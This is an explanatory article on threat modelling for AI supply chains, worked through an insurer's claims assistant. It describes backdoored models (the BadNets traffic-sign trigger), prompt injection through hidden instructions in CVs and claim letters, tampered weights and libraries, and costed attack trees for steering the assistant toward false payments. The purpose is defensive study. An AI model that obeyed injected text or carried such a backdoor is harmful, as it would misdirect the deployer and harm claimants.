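# Threat analysis of AI components and their supply chains: data, models, software, services and supplier disclosure

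## What a threat analysis is and what an AI supply chain contains

The organisation that runs an AI system, the deployer, has usually made only a small part of it. Others supply the rest as datasets, model files, software packages, hardware and hosted services. Each separately supplied part is a component. The AI supply chain is all the components, people and processes that produce, change, store and deliver the system, from the first collection of data to daily operation. Threat analysis, which many engineers call threat modelling, means working out who could harm such a system, by what path and with what effect, and deciding what to do about it.

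### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

People often use "threat", "vulnerability", "attack" and "risk" interchangeably in conversation. A householder who keeps a spare key under the doormat illustrates the differences. The threat is that a stranger gets in and takes things. The vulnerability is the key under the mat. The attack is somebody taking the key and opening the door. The risk combines the likelihood of that attack with how much the householder could lose.

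NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar technical definitions in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for example by destroying information, disclosing it or cutting off access to it. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threat could exploit. Risk is typically a function of likelihood and impact, but the guide prescribes no formula for combining them. Likelihood includes both the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt does damage. NIST's glossary entry *attack* covers only malicious activity, whereas a threat can also be accidental, as when the householder's son leaves the door open. Even specialists use the terms loosely. NIST's glossary entry *threat* collects some twenty definitions from the agency's own publications, and one of them equates a threat with "the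 likelihood or frequency of a harmful event", which the guide treats as a component of risk.

Attackers can also combine weaknesses. Suppose the householder has pinned the alarm code to the wall just inside the front door. A burglar can exploit the note only after someone has used the key. NIST therefore considers it more useful to work through threat scenarios, which are ordered sequences of events, than to study weaknesses one at a time. Attackers also adapt. If the householder moves the key to a safer place, the burglar may try the back window.

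In the supply-chain version of the problem, the locksmith who cut the householder's key kept a copy. The householder can search the whole house and find nothing wrong with it.

### The four questions

Most methods of threat analysis are ways of answering four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? The security consultant Adam Shostack developed these questions between 2006 and 2014. The methods differ in their diagrams and checklists. STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, is among the best known.

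In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) objects to phrasing the first question as "what are we building?", as many people do, because it brings in everything that already exists. Existing parts are hard to change, so the analysis keeps reopening old decisions. He is also wary of widening the view of a system, because analysts can then act on a smaller share of their findings.

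This advice is hard to apply to a supply chain, where nearly everything already exists and belongs to somebody else. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, warns against the opposite mistake of losing the big picture when parts of a system may depend on one another. A deployer can respect both warnings if it treats its own decisions as the thing it is working on. It cannot rewrite a supplier's training data, but it can choose the supplier, the version, the component's access and the contract terms. To choose well, it has to know what could go wrong further up the chain.

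On the third question, Shostack's options are to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The UK's Government Digital Service lists mitigating, monitoring or acknowledging the risk. Monitoring is useful as a separate option when the deployer cannot inspect a component. Shostack means the fourth question to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. The manifesto's version requires only a "good enough" job, which suits organisations that are just starting. NIST notes that any risk assessment is useful for a limited time, and a new release from a supplier can make it out of date immediately.

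### One model, from data to daily use

An insurer might want a language model to draft replies to claimants. The provider, the company that develops the model, begins by collecting data. Crawlers fetch web pages, and other programs remove duplicates and filter what remains. The provider then decides how much of each kind of text to use. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an open project under the standards body OASIS, gives an example mixture of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Anyone who changes those proportions changes the model without editing any documents, so the coalition wants developers to protect the record of the proportions cryptographically.

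In training, a program runs the data through the model, compares the output with the desired output, and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A model has hundreds of millions of them or more, and an engineer cannot read them as a programmer reads code. The training program, however, is ordinary software and has dependencies, which are the packages it needs to run. One of these might be the PyTorch framework, which needs further packages that nobody on the team chose. During training, the provider saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far. A later training run may start from one of these or from another organisation's model.

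Fine-tuning is another, usually much shorter, round of training for a particular task, here perhaps on several thousand good claims letters. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, different teams typically handle the successive stages and keep the model in separate storage between stages. A malicious insider with access to that storage could change the weights, and every application built on the model would inherit the change.

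Packaging saves the weights in a file that other people can load and adds settings and supporting files. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others can also carry program code, which may run as soon as somebody opens the file.

A release pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests, signs and publishes software or model files. It places the files in a registry, an online catalogue from which others download models or packages. (Security agencies also use "model registry" to mean a deployer's own record of the versions it has tested and approved.) The publisher can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change at all. A signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher makes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Hashes and signatures help a recipient confirm that the file is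 the one the publisher released, but they don't show that the publisher's own copy was sound.

In the next stage, integration, the insurer's developers connect the model to the serving software that runs it and to filters on its inputs and outputs. They also give it a retrieval corpus, a store of policy documents and past letters. The system searches this store for relevant passages and passes them to the model with each claimant's question. The supply chain continues to change once operation begins, as staff add documents to the corpus, developers install updates, and the provider releases new versions. If the insurer rents access to a hosted model over the internet instead of downloading a file, it can't see the packaging and release stages, and the provider may be able to replace the model without the insurer doing anything.

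### The parts of the chain

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber agency, is a convenient source for the list of parts in an AI supply chain. It first published its guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with seven partner agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies offer the guidance as advice and leave each organisation to set priorities by its own risk assessment. According to the Directorate's summary of the revisions, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the March edition kept the structure and added sections on revising risk management, quarantining outside data before use, and testing models' performance.

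The agencies name six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition issued by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), gives the fullest description of each part. Software means any software used at any point in the AI life cycle, including training frameworks, their libraries and, by implication, the release pipeline. Most risks to infrastructure and hardware resemble those of conventional computing, but the drivers and firmware of the specialised processors that AI systems rely on add some exposure. Third-party services range from cloud storage for a dataset to a supplier that develops and manages the entire system.

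The six categories make a good working list if the analyst interprets two of them broadly. "Training data" should also cover retrieved documents, because a retrieval corpus like the insurer's can change what the model writes without any training. Third-party services overlap with all the other categories. A hosted model, for example, is a model, third-party software and a service at once, and an analyst who files it under only one heading will miss threats that belong to the others.

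Other bodies divide the AI supply chain differently. The Coalition for Secure AI uses four divisions and separates the generation of a model from its integration and use. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) counts seven data components and deliberately leaves out computing power, human talent and AI agents. The table shows approximately how the three schemes correspond.

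| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Coalition for Secure AI | Sherman, Atlantic Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Data | Training data; testing data |
| Models | Model | Models; model architectures; model weights |
| Software | Application | Software development kits (SDKs) |
| Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Outside his scope |
| Hardware | Infrastructure | Outside his scope |
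| Third-party services | No division of their own | Application programming interfaces (APIs) |

An API lets one program send data to another and get data back, as when an app sends a question to a hosted model and receives a reply. An SDK is ready-made code that developers add to an app so that it can do this.

Sherman divides the supply chain more finely because he sees policymakers focusing on one component and neglecting the rest, first the quantity of training data some years ago and then model weights. Separating architecture, the layout through which data flows, from weights makes sense because two teams can train the same architecture on different data and get models that behave very differently. Testing data also merits a separate category because it is used to evaluate everything else, and the eight agencies point out that a comparison against tampered reference data is worthless.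 Sherman finds that established measures such as access controls and encryption already address many of the risks to these components. He finds them less effective against poisoning, which is tampering with data to change a model's behaviour, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

The six-part list is less detailed on data and models, but it is the only one of the three with a separate category for outside services, and a deployer who rents most of its system needs that category.

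### Where the subject came from

Threat modelling developed in commercial software. Shostack traces much of the early work to Microsoft employees between about 1999 and 2012, starting with an internal paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg on threats to the company's products.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early and influential demonstration that attackers can exploit the way a model is supplied. It considers a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it scores well on test images. The attacker wants the model to pass that test but also wants to control its output whenever a chosen trigger appears. Gu and colleagues built a detector of US traffic signs that labelled about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a yellow square the size of a sticky note. Its average accuracy on clean images was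 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector that had not been tampered with, so the user's test would have given almost no sign of the attack.

The researchers then acted as a victim who retrains a backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, whereas the trigger barely affected a model retrained from one without a backdoor. When the researchers amplified the neurons responsible, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and also dropped somewhat on clean ones. The setup helped the attacker because the victim retrained only the network's last layers, a common practice at the time, which left the layers that detected the trigger unchanged.

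Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models, and called this the "model supply chain" by analogy with physical goods. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of models, 22 entries had no hash. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments beneath it mentioned this. The researchers suspected a forgotten update, not an attack, but the unreported mismatch suggests that few users would have noticed a real attack.

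The other half of the history comes from ordinary software. In December 2020 investigators disclosed that intruders had planted malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network-management software, which customers then installed as routine maintenance. US Executive Order 14028 followed in May 2021, and in response a US agency set out that year what a software bill of materials (SBOM) must contain (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). An SBOM is a machine-readable inventory of a product's contents, which the NSA (2026) calls a "list of ingredients". The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued the current edition of these requirements, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners now tell organisations to require an equivalent list for AI alongside the SBOM, though they describe such lists as still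 emerging.

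## Why a model cannot be analysed apart from its software

The case for studying a model together with its software is a short argument:

1. A model acts only through software.
2. Whoever controls that software controls what the model receives and what happens to its output.
3. Attackers take the cheapest path to their goal.
4. An analysis of the model alone therefore misses some of the attacker's paths and misjudges the damage at the end of them.

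The argument mostly holds, but the claims about control and cost need qualifying. Once qualified, they are equally strong reasons not to study the software without the model.

### The software a model needs

The insurer's model depends on retrieval, serving and filtering software for every reply. Another program combines the claimant's question, the retrieved passages and the insurer's standing instructions into a single text, the prompt, and a mail program sends the reply. The model's weights are stored as a file, which cannot answer a claimant without these programs.

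In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a blog post that CISA published in August 2023, Lai and Spring argued that AI is "a type of software system". Its makers should therefore start with the security practices that engineers already expect of other software, from first design to retirement. They complained that AI engineers kept skipping these practices and leaving the resulting problems for later. CISA repeated the point in its AI roadmap for 2023–2024, which it has since archived.

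Lai and Spring also made the stronger claim that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. They considered an attacker who crafts an image that a model will misclassify, perhaps to hide an object from security-camera software. The attacker could also change the model's output by breaking into the surrounding system, using methods that attackers already know well.

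A model is surrounded by more software than one might expect. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a reference system built from 48 projects, all of them open source. To choose the projects, Cesarano and Monperrus listed the roles that software has to fill, such as scheduling training runs, storing searchable documents and keeping a registry of models. They collected candidates for each role with a language model's help, and kept only those whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog. Finally, they checked that every role had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version.

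Those projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. The researchers traced these to 11,508 transitive packages, which add 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in the 48 projects, an operator therefore also takes on nearly four lines of dependency code. Shared infrastructure, such as the tools that package, deploy and monitor programs, makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and brings in most of the transitive packages. A compromise there can reach data collection, training and serving at once. Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate this danger with the tampered release of the LiteLLM package in early 2026.

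Cesarano and Monperrus call their sample representative, not exhaustive, and the language model's suggestions may have favoured well-known projects. The totals are too low in some respects, because the researchers did not trace the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, and their map of dependencies between projects omits things a program needs only while it runs, such as the drivers for its processors. In other respects the totals are too high for any particular deployer. An insurer that rents a hosted model runs few of the training tools itself, although its provider relies on similar tools, and a program may never execute much of the code in the packages it installs. Lines of code measure how much an operator takes on trust, but not how many ways an attacker could get in.

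### Files that people can read and files that they can't

A model needs software, but an engineer cannot examine it as software. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the files in an AI supply chain into symbolic and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts include training scripts, configuration files and prompt templates (the fixed wording that a developer puts around each question). People write their logic or generate it with a program, and an engineer can work out what they do by reading them or regenerating them from source. Trained artifacts include model weights and anything derived from them, such as fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions. Their behaviour comes from data and partly random training, and nobody can work it out by inspection alone.

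The difference between scripts and models matters most when something changes. If a colleague edits a script, a comparison tool will show the edited line, and a reviewer can ask why it is there. After a model is fine-tuned, the same kind of comparison may show millions of slightly different numbers. Even if the model's hash matches, the reviewer won't know how the model responds to a particular phrase.

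The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. Nobody reads 392 million lines of code, so much of the symbolic material is readable only in principle. Prompt templates are harder to classify because anyone can read their words, but the effect of those words depends on the weights. The same template can work well with one model and badly with another. The distinction still helps an analyst separate the parts where reviewing the contents could settle the question from those where somebody has to run the system and observe how it behaves.

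### One published model, several behaviours

Tests of a published model describe a deployed system only if the system runs the model as it was run in testing. Filters, quantization and routing rules can each make the test results inapplicable, even when the published file is unchanged.

A filter may block a reply, rewrite it or make the model try again. If somebody altered the insurer's filter so that it deleted every mention of the right to appeal, tests of the model alone would not detect the change. Such tests can also overstate the risk if the filter blocks alarming answers that the model gives in a laboratory.

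Quantization stores each weight less precisely, much like rounding 0.7312 to 0.73, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, it can measurably change accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning or sit close to a decision boundary. If the insurer sends every claim with a fraud score above 0.80 to an investigator, a claim that scored 0.801 with the original weights might score 0.799 with the rounded ones and be paid without investigation. People often still call the rounded version by the original's name. Even with identical weights, the software that translates a model's operations for a particular processor can alter the numerical results.

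Routing rules determine which version of a model answers each request. Operators use them to try a new version on a fraction of their customers. An attacker who can edit the rules could send some customers' requests to an old or tampered model while the approved one remained unchanged and still passed its tests.

Some failures come from combinations of components. A retrieval system uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that a program can search by meaning. An index stores these lists, which work only with the embedding model that produced them. If staff update that model without rebuilding the index, the search returns less relevant passages and no program reports an error. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a team whose system starts giving worse answers after three changes in two weeks: a rebuilt index, a stricter filter and an edited system prompt. Response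 times and error rates look normal. Unless the team has recorded which versions produced each reply, it can't tell which change caused the problem, or whether an intruder made one of them.

All this suggests that whoever controls the software also controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. But an attacker doesn't always need that control. For example, a claimant who writes to the insurer supplies part of the prompt without running any of the insurer's programs.

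### Do attackers take the cheapest path?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that academics study elaborate attacks on models while real attackers use simple ones. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute it can search efficiently for input changes that make the model err.

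In a 2023 presentation of the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients. They then examined data from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

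Apruzzese and colleagues' account of spam detection at Facebook shows why a model's weaknesses may matter less inside a larger system. Facebook passes events through several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that most academic attacks target, is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave any cost in money. The researchers wanted threat models to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities in relation to the whole system, and to count human effort as well as money.

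This evidence is suggestive but thin. The presentation's own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only what somebody noticed, and backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions. It adds a good reason, which is that outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or query it freely. However, it cites Apruzzese's earlier work for the lack of real incidents and doesn't report a new search.

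The weaker claim, that attackers prefer methods that take little money or effort, is much easier to believe, but it doesn't follow that those methods always go through ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus mention earlier research that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60. The easiest method also depends on the attacker's access and skills. Someone who has stolen an administrator's password has little reason to study the insurer's model. A dishonest claimant with no password or technical training can still write a letter, and the model may be their easiest way in. Lai and Spring's advice to put AI-specific problems second is therefore better suited to defending against the intruder with the password than against the claimant.

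### What tools for software miss

When somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and publish a new version. Scanners can then check an organisation's installed versions against a list of known flaws. This process doesn't work for poisoning and backdoors, because the behaviour is in the weights and there is no faulty line to correct. The owner may have to retrain or replace the model instead. According to *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, model files are opaque and only deep analysis can tell a tampered model from a sound one. Securing the other programs would not help either, since even flawless serving software would have delivered the wrong labels computed by the backdoored traffic-sign detector from 2017.

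The other main example is prompt injection, in which an outsider writes text that a language model reads as part of its task, and the model follows instructions in that text. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security specialists against treating prompt injection as a familiar problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

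In SQL injection, somebody types text into a web page and a database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text is never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes prompt injection possible. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to give the developers' instructions priority, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. He calls the model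 an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged person can trick into using its privileges for them.

His remedies are mostly software. He wants ordinary code, which behaves predictably, to limit what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between two developers that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. He measures the impact of an attack by the worst someone could do with direct access to the model's tools. On this view, the weakness is in the model, but nobody can judge how serious it is without looking at the software.

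Restricting the model's privileges might stop a hidden instruction in a CV from making the model send emails or delete files. It would not stop the CV from getting a high score, because scoring CVs is the job the recruiter gave the model. Nor would it stop a backdoor from making the insurer's model give certain claimants bad advice. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate it may have picked the wrong task for a language model.

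Developers' discussions partly support both camps. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on the model registry Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They analysed 753 by hand and identified 32 kinds of security issue and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe loading of files were among the most frequent issues, much as the software camp would expect. But fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. Developers also often solved a problem in one part of a system by changing another part.

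The large total is approximate because the researchers tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of which were about security. Developers can also discuss only what they have noticed. Frequent complaints about dependencies are good evidence that dependencies cause trouble, but a lack of complaints about a backdoor is almost no evidence that there isn't one.

### What to keep from each side

A joint analysis can start from each attacker's position and follow the path through the components to something of value. For the insurer, a claimant's path might run from a letter to the prompt, then through the model to a tool that approves payments. Someone who maintains a dependency of the serving software could publish a malicious update that reads or alters every prompt and reply, without knowing anything about machine learning. An insider at the provider could alter the weights so that the insurer's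 letters contain false advice, even while every program at the insurer works as intended.

The software specialists contribute an inventory of components, attention to who has access to what, and the habit of asking what resources an attacker would need for each path. Their order of work is also a reasonable default, because fixing a known flaw in an exposed server should not wait for a study of the model's weights.

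Model specialists assume that the output may be harmful even when every signature is valid and every program is up to date. The insurer should therefore test the system as claimants will encounter it, with its filters, quantized weights and routing rules. It should also test the model without the filters, since an attacker or a careless update might remove them. Code can enforce a limit on payments but can't easily judge whether a letter gives sound advice, so a person may have to read the most important letters. The remaining risk needs an owner who has agreed to accept it.

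### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an AI tool played some part in the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps, based on the company's incident report.

In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold the keys to its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fictitious company, interviewed him several times and asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control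 of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. They drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

Commentators have drawn very different lessons from the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, focused on AI. Vibe coding means writing software by telling an AI model in plain language what to build. The first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the response of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that AI "is just making hacking so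 much easier now". Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, written the day before the company's report, expected AI to strengthen such attacks soon.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's AI was the only new element in the hack. The other steps used a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model".

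Segal's reading fits the dated steps best. The first engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software, and attackers could have used the same trick on someone with no interest in AI. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but the only AI the attackers used in the dated steps was Binance's own tool. Both men also have a stake in the matter, since Zhao founded the company that lost the money and Segal's firm developed a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls.

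The theft might have succeeded without the AI tool, because the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the two developers another way. An analyst would have missed the fake job interview and the signing service, where the money was, by examining only the tool's model, and would have missed the route the attackers took on 20 October by reviewing only Binance's ordinary software.

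Constantin's account fits two explanations of that step, which call for different fixes. The attackers may have fed the tool text that misled its model, in which case Binance would need to limit what the tool can do after reading untrusted material. Or they may have used the engineer's own access to a tool with wide permissions. In that case the model would not be at fault, and Binance would need to narrow those permissions.

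## Mapping the system and ranking its threats

A threat analysis of a whole supply chain can follow seven steps:

1. Fix the scope and decide what to protect.
2. List the components by stage of development.
3. Draw the data flows and mark the trust boundaries, where data, code or control passes between parties that the deployer trusts to different degrees.
4. Record who can write to each component, read it, replace it or switch it off.
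5. List the threats.
6. Rank them.
7. Choose a response to each threat and name someone to carry it out.

In practice analysts go back and forth, because a threat often reveals a component that nobody had put on the map.

Suppose the insurer builds a claims assistant. It reads a claimant's letter, looks up the policy, drafts a reply and suggests a payment, which a claims handler approves or changes. It runs on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a public hub. A contractor fine-tuned the model on 40,000 past claims. The retrieval corpus holds the insurer's policy documents. An open-source gateway library passes each request to the model, or to an outside provider's hosted model when the insurer's own is down.

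### Scope and what to protect

The scope should cover the insurer's choices of base model and version, contractor, gateway permissions and information to send to the provider. A first analysis could reasonably leave out the processors in the insurer's servers, provided somebody records the exclusion so that later readers know it was deliberate.

Analysts usually list assets at this point, such as money, claim files and the model. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, recommends also naming invariants, which are properties that must stay true whatever happens. The insurer might choose these:

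- No payment leaves without a handler's approval.
- No claimant sees another claimant's file.
- No letter misstates the right to appeal.
- Staff can still settle claims when the assistant is down.

Beyer argues that without invariants, people judge a threat's severity by how technical or new the component looks. Beyer works for a security firm and is promoting the firm's method, but the advice takes little effort to follow and makes the later ranking easier to defend.

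### Who controls each component

Several parties can control a single component. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, divide those who control data into creators, aggregators, hosts and users. An aggregator or a host could change what a model learns, even though the aggregator may store none of the dataset it defines and the host may not know that a picture it stores belongs to a dataset.

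The insurer's map might begin like this. "Engineers" are the insurer's own staff who run its release pipeline.

| Stage and component | Can write to it | Can read it | Can replace it | Can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data: 40,000 past claims | Claims staff, contractor | Claims staff, contractor | Contractor | Insurer |
| Training: base model | Publisher | Anyone | Publisher, hub | Publisher, hub |
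| Training: fine-tuned model | Contractor | Contractor, engineers | Contractor, engineers | Engineers |
| Delivery: release pipeline | Engineers | Engineers, cloud supplier | Engineers, cloud supplier | Engineers, cloud supplier |
| Integration: gateway library | Its maintainers | Anyone | Maintainers, package registry, engineers | Engineers |
| Integration: retrieval corpus | Policy staff | Policy staff, claims handlers | Storage administrators | Storage administrators |
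| Operation: hosted model | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Writing a component and replacing it need separate columns, because the package registry can't edit the gateway's source code but could deliver a different file under the same name. The effect of switching a component off also varies by row. If the hub removes the base model, the insurer still has its copy, whereas the provider can end access to the hosted model overnight.

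The contractor can write to both the claims and the fine-tuned model, so one password stolen from the contractor could expose both. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) AI Exchange guide, explains why such access is riskier than in ordinary software work. Programmers typically test ordinary software with fake data, but a developer has to train a model on real data. The contractor's computers therefore hold 40,000 real claims, perhaps with medical details. The training tools run on the same computers, so a malicious package in those tools could copy the claims or alter the model's weights.

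Only the provider fills in the last row. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security in critical infrastructure, calls this a "visibility gap" because researchers often assume that an analyst can inspect the data, models and dependencies, while operators frequently rely on AI that a vendor controls. When nobody has the answer for a cell, the analyst should write "unknown" so that somebody can follow it up.

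Some rows need splitting because they cover several components. The Coalition for Secure AI counts four in a retrieval system: the embedding model, the database that stores the embeddings, the search algorithm, and the program that arranges the results for the model. Different people may control each one, and someone who tampers with the embedding model could make the search return the wrong policy without changing any documents.

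### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram contains processes (running programs), data stores, external entities (people or systems outside the one under study), and the data flows that connect them. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), analysts later added trust boundaries to show different levels of trust and keep the assessment of complex systems manageable.

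The insurer needs two drawings, one of which shows the assistant at work. The claimant, an external entity, sends a letter. The assistant, a process, searches the corpus, a data store, and sends the letter and the relevant passages to the gateway. The gateway forwards them to the local or the hosted model, and the draft returns by the same route to the handler. Data crosses a trust boundary when the letter arrives and again whenever the gateway calls the provider.

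The other drawing shows how the parts reach the insurer. The contractor downloads the base model from the hub, fine-tunes it and delivers it to the insurer's release pipeline, which installs it on a server. The pipeline also fetches the gateway from a package registry. This drawing adds three trust boundaries that a drawing of only the working assistant would miss: between hub and contractor, between contractor and pipeline, and between registry and pipeline.

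*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) treats a trust boundary as a change in security assumptions between two sides, not as the connection between them. For example, the contractor may sign the finished model only to confirm that it made the file, while the insurer's pipeline accepts the signature as proof that the model is safe to use.

### STRIDE, one element at a time

STRIDE takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat. The analyst goes through the diagram and asks which of them apply to each element. For the gateway, the answers might be:

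| Category | Meaning | Example for the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A package with a similar name passes for the real library |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | A malicious release alters the suggested payments |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No log shows which model wrote a disputed letter |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The library copies claimants' letters to an outsider |
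| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | The library crashes, cutting off both models |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An intruder uses the library's access to reach the claims database |

The number of questions grows quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small firm's system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Asking all six questions about all 46 elements would take 276 checks. Analysts save time by asking only the questions that usually matter for each type of element. In the usual scheme, a process gets all six, a data flow or data store gets three (tampering, disclosure and denial of service), and an external entity gets two (spoofing and repudiation). That leaves 166 checks, plus one more for each data store that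 holds logs.

STRIDE suits ordinary components and needs little training, but it has important gaps. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that analysing one element at a time can miss threats that arise only between components. Suppose the insurer's staff file settled claims in the retrieval corpus as examples. A claimant could hide an instruction in a letter, and the assistant might later retrieve that letter while handling somebody else's claim. An analyst who checks each element separately may find nothing wrong, because outsiders are supposed to send letters and only staff can add to the corpus.

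Beyer identifies two further gaps in STRIDE. It doesn't rank threats, and practitioners dropped its companion scoring system, DREAD, because the scores were too subjective. It also concentrates on people who act without permission. A dishonest employee at the contractor has permission to change the weights, so they would pass every access check. The "can write to it" column helps the analyst consider what harm each authorised person could do.

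### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. Under it, the analyst lists the different ways to reach the goal, and under each way, the steps it requires. Alternatives form an OR branch, where any one is enough, and required steps form an AND branch, where the attacker must complete them all. If the analyst estimates the cost of each step, an AND branch costs the sum of its steps and an OR branch costs as much as its cheapest alternative.

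Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to recommend paying false claims, and that all the costs here are assumed. One way is to take over a gateway maintainer's account for $5,000 and release a tampered version, which the insurer installs automatically at no further cost to the attacker. Another is to break into the contractor's storage for $15,000 and prepare altered weights for $5,000. The gateway route is cheaper. If the insurer starts reviewing new releases, and getting past the review costs another $20,000, the gateway route rises to $25,000. The contractor route is then cheaper, at $20,000, so spending more on protecting the gateway would not raise the attacker's minimum cost.

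The tree is useful only once somebody has thought of the goal. If nobody at the insurer imagines an attacker who wants the claim files rather than the money, drawing a tree won't reveal that threat. Beyer therefore uses STRIDE to find threats and draws trees only for the highest-ranked ones. This also saves time, because a detailed tree for each of 166 answers would take months.

### Catalogues of known threats

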